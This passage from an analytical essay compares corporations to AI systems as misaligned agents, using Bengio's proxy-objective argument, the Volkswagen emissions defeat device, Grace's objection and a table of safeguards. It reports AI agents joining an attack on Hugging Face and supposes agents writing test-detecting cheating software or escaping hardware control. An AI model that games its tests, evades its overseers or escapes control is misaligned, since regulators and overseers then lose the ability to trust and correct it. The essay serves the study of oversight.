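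Bengio uses the comparison to support his claim that a difference in power can amplify a slight misalignment. Society wants firms to provide useful goods and services without doing harm, but that instruction is hard to give directly, so society tells them to maximize profit while obeying the law. Bengio thinks this proxy objective works reasonably well, but it fails where a firm can profit from a monopoly or from pollution that the law does not yet forbid. He expects more powerful firms to find more of these loopholes.

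He compares lobbying to wireheading, a term from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure center of its brain. The animal kept pressing the lever, stopped eating and drinking, and eventually died. Similarly, a firm that persuades lawmakers to permit a profitable kind of pollution has changed the rules that define its objective without doing anything more for the public.

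A fine that deters a weak firm can fail to deter a strong one with the same objective. Suppose breaking a rule earns a firm $10 million and the fine is $40 million. A firm with a 30 percent chance of getting caught expects to pay $12 million, so it obeys. If better lawyers and engineers reduce that chance to 10 percent, the firm expects to pay $4 million, so breaking the rule becomes profitable.

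However, Bengio offers no data on whether powerful firms do more harm per dollar of sales. A firm ten times larger that does ten times the harm would fit Hanson's view that agency losses grow in proportion to the work, and would not be evidence of amplification. Powerful firms also attract more attention from regulators and journalists, which may raise their chance of getting caught.

### Ted Chiang's version

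The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the same comparison to cast doubt on fears of AI. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technologists find this plausible because their own companies try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. He accepted that their fears were probably genuine, but thought they reflected "the inability of technologists to conceive of moderation as a virtue". Extracts from the essay appear in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*.

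Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered him in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander agreed that companies and superintelligent AI have something in common. Facebook consists of people who know that users value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it, and a superintelligent system might be in a similar position. But he argued that this resemblance isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't show that nobody will build a fusion plant. He added that the worry started with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later.

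*Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (Digitopoly, 2017), an economist's reply, disputed Chiang's description of Google, Facebook and Amazon as free from antitrust scrutiny. It argued that they receive plenty of scrutiny, which makes them restrain their use of monopoly power. It also criticized Chiang for never settling whether AI is a problem.

Alexander is right that the origin of a fear has little bearing on whether it is justified. Some of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's point, which was mainly a warning about capitalism. If so, the two warnings are compatible, since the commercial pressures Chiang describes may also make AI companies lenient overseers.

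### Volkswagen's cars under test

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a good test of the analogy because investigators eventually learned both what regulators had measured and what the cars actually emitted. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission standards. In the standard laboratory test, a car drove on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. For these cars, the limit on nitrogen oxides, which are a serious health concern, was about 0.044 grams per kilometer. Regulators used the laboratory result as a proxy for emissions on real roads.

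According to The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), Volkswagen's engineers realized that a new diesel engine could not meet both the company's performance goals and the upcoming American emissions limits, and decided to cheat. They wrote software that could recognize when a car was being tested. A car's sensors make this fairly easy, because on some test rollers the front wheels turn while the rear wheels stand still, which rarely happens on a road.

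EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, cars with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with the larger engine up to nine times. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue* reports that around eleven million vehicles worldwide had noticeable discrepancies between test and road emissions.

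A small team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions. The council gave the university about $69,000 to test diesel cars sold in America.

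For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads. They also had two of the cars tested in the California regulator's laboratory. The table shows nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the legal limit.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
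|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW | no data | 1 or less, but about 10 on hilly roads |

The Jetta therefore emitted 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, and none of the cars showed a fault. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, although it stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady speed.

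Thompson and colleagues accused nobody of cheating and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Their caution was reasonable, since the BMW's result on hilly roads shows that a high reading isn't enough to prove fraud. The proof came in September 2015, when Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating to the California regulator. That was more than two years after the road tests, which Carder and colleagues date to the spring of 2013.

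Volkswagen spent part of that time hiding the evidence. The US Department of Justice charged the company with concealing its cheating from regulators and destroying documents. According to Automotive Fleet, Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager who dealt with American regulators, emailed a colleague on the day he learned of the road study: "It should first be decided whether we are honest." The department also charged Schmidt and several others, including a supervisor responsible for quality management and product safety.

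### What the case says about capability gaps

The case fits Bengio's account in that Volkswagen met a measurable target while defeating its purpose, though by fraud rather than through a loophole. Carder and colleagues note that the EPA had sued Volkswagen over similar devices in its 1973 models, a case the company settled for $120,000. Regulators therefore knew that a manufacturer could do this, but they kept relying on a test that a car could be programmed to detect.

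However, the overseers could catch Volkswagen without knowing more about engines than it did. They only had to measure the exhaust on the road, which a team with a small grant could do. This is encouraging for anyone who has to oversee a more capable AI system, but the method works only if someone can measure the true objective directly. It also worked because Volkswagen's software didn't detect the road test. More capable software might have detected the extra weight of the instruments and turned the emissions controls on.

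Carder and colleagues suggest that regulators measure emissions on the road and either change the laboratory schedule from time to time or keep it secret until the day of the test. Bevan and Hood recommend similar unpredictability in hospital inspections.

The penalties came to $2.8 billion for the crimes and $1.5 billion for civil claims, on top of a separate settlement worth several billion dollars. The first two sums amount to about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States. But an executive who saw only a 10 percent chance of getting caught would have expected an average penalty of $730 a car. Better detection would have made the same fines a stronger deterrent.

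The profit motive may not be enough to make a firm cheat. BMW sold diesel cars in the same market under the same rules, yet its car mostly stayed within the limit on the road. Li and colleagues found similarly wide differences between AI models, so the objective and the opportunity probably explain only part of the behavior in both cases.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that the usual case for an AI catastrophe proves too much, because it also applies to corporations. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals differ from human ones, and a goal such as maximizing revenue can be useful for a while and blatantly harmful later. They can also do far more than any individual and tend to accumulate wealth and power. By this reasoning, corporations should eventually take control of the future from humans and ruin it. They do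 cause serious problems, but few people consider them a threat to human existence.

She considers reasons corporations might be an exception, such as that they are made up of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough. If one of these reasons makes corporations safe, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention it and show that it doesn't also protect us from AI systems. This is a fair demand, and many short versions of the argument don't meet it.

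The four-premise argument can partly answer this objection, because it depends on the capability gap between a system and its overseers. A corporation is far more capable than one customer, but it is overseen by a state with courts, tax inspectors and police, and watched by other firms. Together, these overseers are often more capable than the corporation, and when they aren't, the gap is small. The history of corporations is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do if its overseers were much less capable than it was.

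Governments are arguably a better comparison, since the largest ones are much more powerful than any corporation. Some have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have seized great power over their own people with disastrous results. No government has ruled everyone or lasted forever. Governments have clearly done more harm than corporations, though far less than human extinction. They may also be the reason corporations look so harmless, because no government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons.

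This reply weakens Grace's argument without refuting it. Governments differ from firms in their purposes as well as their power, so their worse record could have causes other than power. The world has also survived governments so far, though people dispute whether that is mostly due to restraint or luck.

Grace also imagines AI systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People might buy too much from Amazon, but killing everyone would never be the best way to sell them things. This argument sounds right for any system that needs customers and that the police could stop. It is less reassuring for a system whose goal doesn't depend on people, or that is strong enough to ignore the law. Grace treats how hard it would be for AI to take over as an empirical question, and a wider capability gap would presumably make it easier.

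### What large groups of people can't do

Whether firms resemble very capable AI systems depends on what a large group can do that one person can't. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that firms greatly outperform individuals only on work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than to pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against a team drawn from the whole world.

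Having more employees does little to improve a firm's strategy. Suppose, for example, that people's ideas vary in quality around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a firm always picks the best idea its employees suggest. On average, the best idea scores 115 with 10 employees, 125 with 100 and 132 with 1,000. A real firm would probably do worse, because this calculation assumes that people think independently and that a manager can recognize the best idea. Because a manager must approve plans, a firm also seldom acts on a plan that nobody in it understands, which makes its behavior easier for outsiders to understand too.

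Adding people doesn't shorten work that has to happen in sequence either. If a project takes one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must be done in sequence, 1,000 people will still need slightly more than 10 days. A thousand copies of an AI system that works 100 times as fast as a person would need about two and a half hours.

AISafety.info uses Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence based on speed, on collective effort and on quality of thought. Firms come close only to the collective kind. People working together won't write an operating system in a minute, however many there are, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

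The people in a firm also have interests of their own. Arbital notes that executives may pass up company profit because they could personally face prosecution. Even tobacco companies, which Arbital gives as an example of psychopathic behavior, employ people who would object to a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. If a company gained from having a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the risk would get only part of the benefit.

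Arbital compares firms with an imagined system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which cooperates perfectly with its copies and can improve its own design. Some of these properties are still hypothetical. The AI agents of 2026 work quickly and companies can copy them easily, but they often contradict themselves on hard problems and depend on hardware that people own. A comparison between firms and AI systems therefore has to distinguish current systems from feared future ones.

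| Feature | Firms | AI systems | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human members | Employees can refuse an order or report it | Copies may share the same dispositions, and no human need take part | More dangerous |
| Speed | No faster than their employees on work done in sequence | Often much faster than people | More dangerous |
| Copying | Must hire and train each worker | Can run many copies wherever there is hardware | More dangerous, though a test of one copy is informative about the others |
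| Coherence | Members have conflicting interests | Inconsistent on hard tasks today, but future copies might share one goal | Safer now, more dangerous if coherence improves |
| Growth limits | Customers, capital, staff and rivals | Chips, electricity and money that people control | Safer now, more dangerous if systems can improve themselves or get hardware without permission |
| Dependence on law | Need the law to own property and enforce contracts, and can be fined | Own nothing, but fines and prison don't deter them | Safer while people control the hardware, more dangerous if a copy escapes |

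Human members are probably the most important of these safeguards, but the Volkswagen case shows that this safeguard can fail for years. Suppose 50 employees know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that nobody reports it for six years is only about 5 percent. Volkswagen sold its rigged cars in America for about six years before outsiders exposed them, so either fewer people knew or they were much less willing to speak. Employees of one company share a boss and often a culture, so their decisions to stay silent aren't independent.

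Copies of one AI system may be even less independent, but they don't always act alike. About 500 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents didn't take part in the attack on Hugging Face. That didn't prevent the attack, because quietly declining to help offers much less protection than telling an overseer.

Limits on growth may come from the world as well as from hardware. Grace notes that in competitive activities, better performance on both sides can cancel out, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defense lawyers. Other tasks have little room for improvement. These limits make AI systems less dangerous than one might fear, but they don't make them safer than firms, which face the same limits.

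The law restrains firms because they depend on legal recognition. A company can't own a factory or sue a customer unless the state recognizes it as a legal entity, whereas a computer program can run without legal status. As long as people control the machines an AI system runs on, though, they can deny it money and access more completely than they can a firm.

### Firms without people

Companies increasingly use AI systems to do their work, although the comparison treats firms and AI systems as alternatives. Kuipers imagined that this could lead to a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. Such a company could keep the legal rights that an AI system lacks, such as owning property, signing contracts and paying lobbyists, but it would have no employees who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. It would combine the most dangerous entries in the first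 and last rows of the table.

Volkswagen needed its engineers' cooperation to build its cheating software, and The Truth About Cars mentions an unidentified second company that helped. A carmaker that relied on AI agents to write its engine software might need neither the engineers' cooperation nor outside help. If it told the agents to pass the emissions test and meet the performance goals, they might write similar software even though no manager had decided to cheat. Investigators would then find no email like Schmidt's, although they could search the agents' records if the company had kept them.

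To test how much protection human members provide, researchers could have AI agents run a simulated carmaker with conflicting targets of this kind. Some groups would contain copies of one model, some would contain several models, and some would include a human engineer. Researchers would count how often any member refused to write the cheating software, and how often one reported it to a simulated regulator. If the mixed groups reported it more often than the groups of copies, regulators would have a reason to require some variety among the agents that do safety-critical work.
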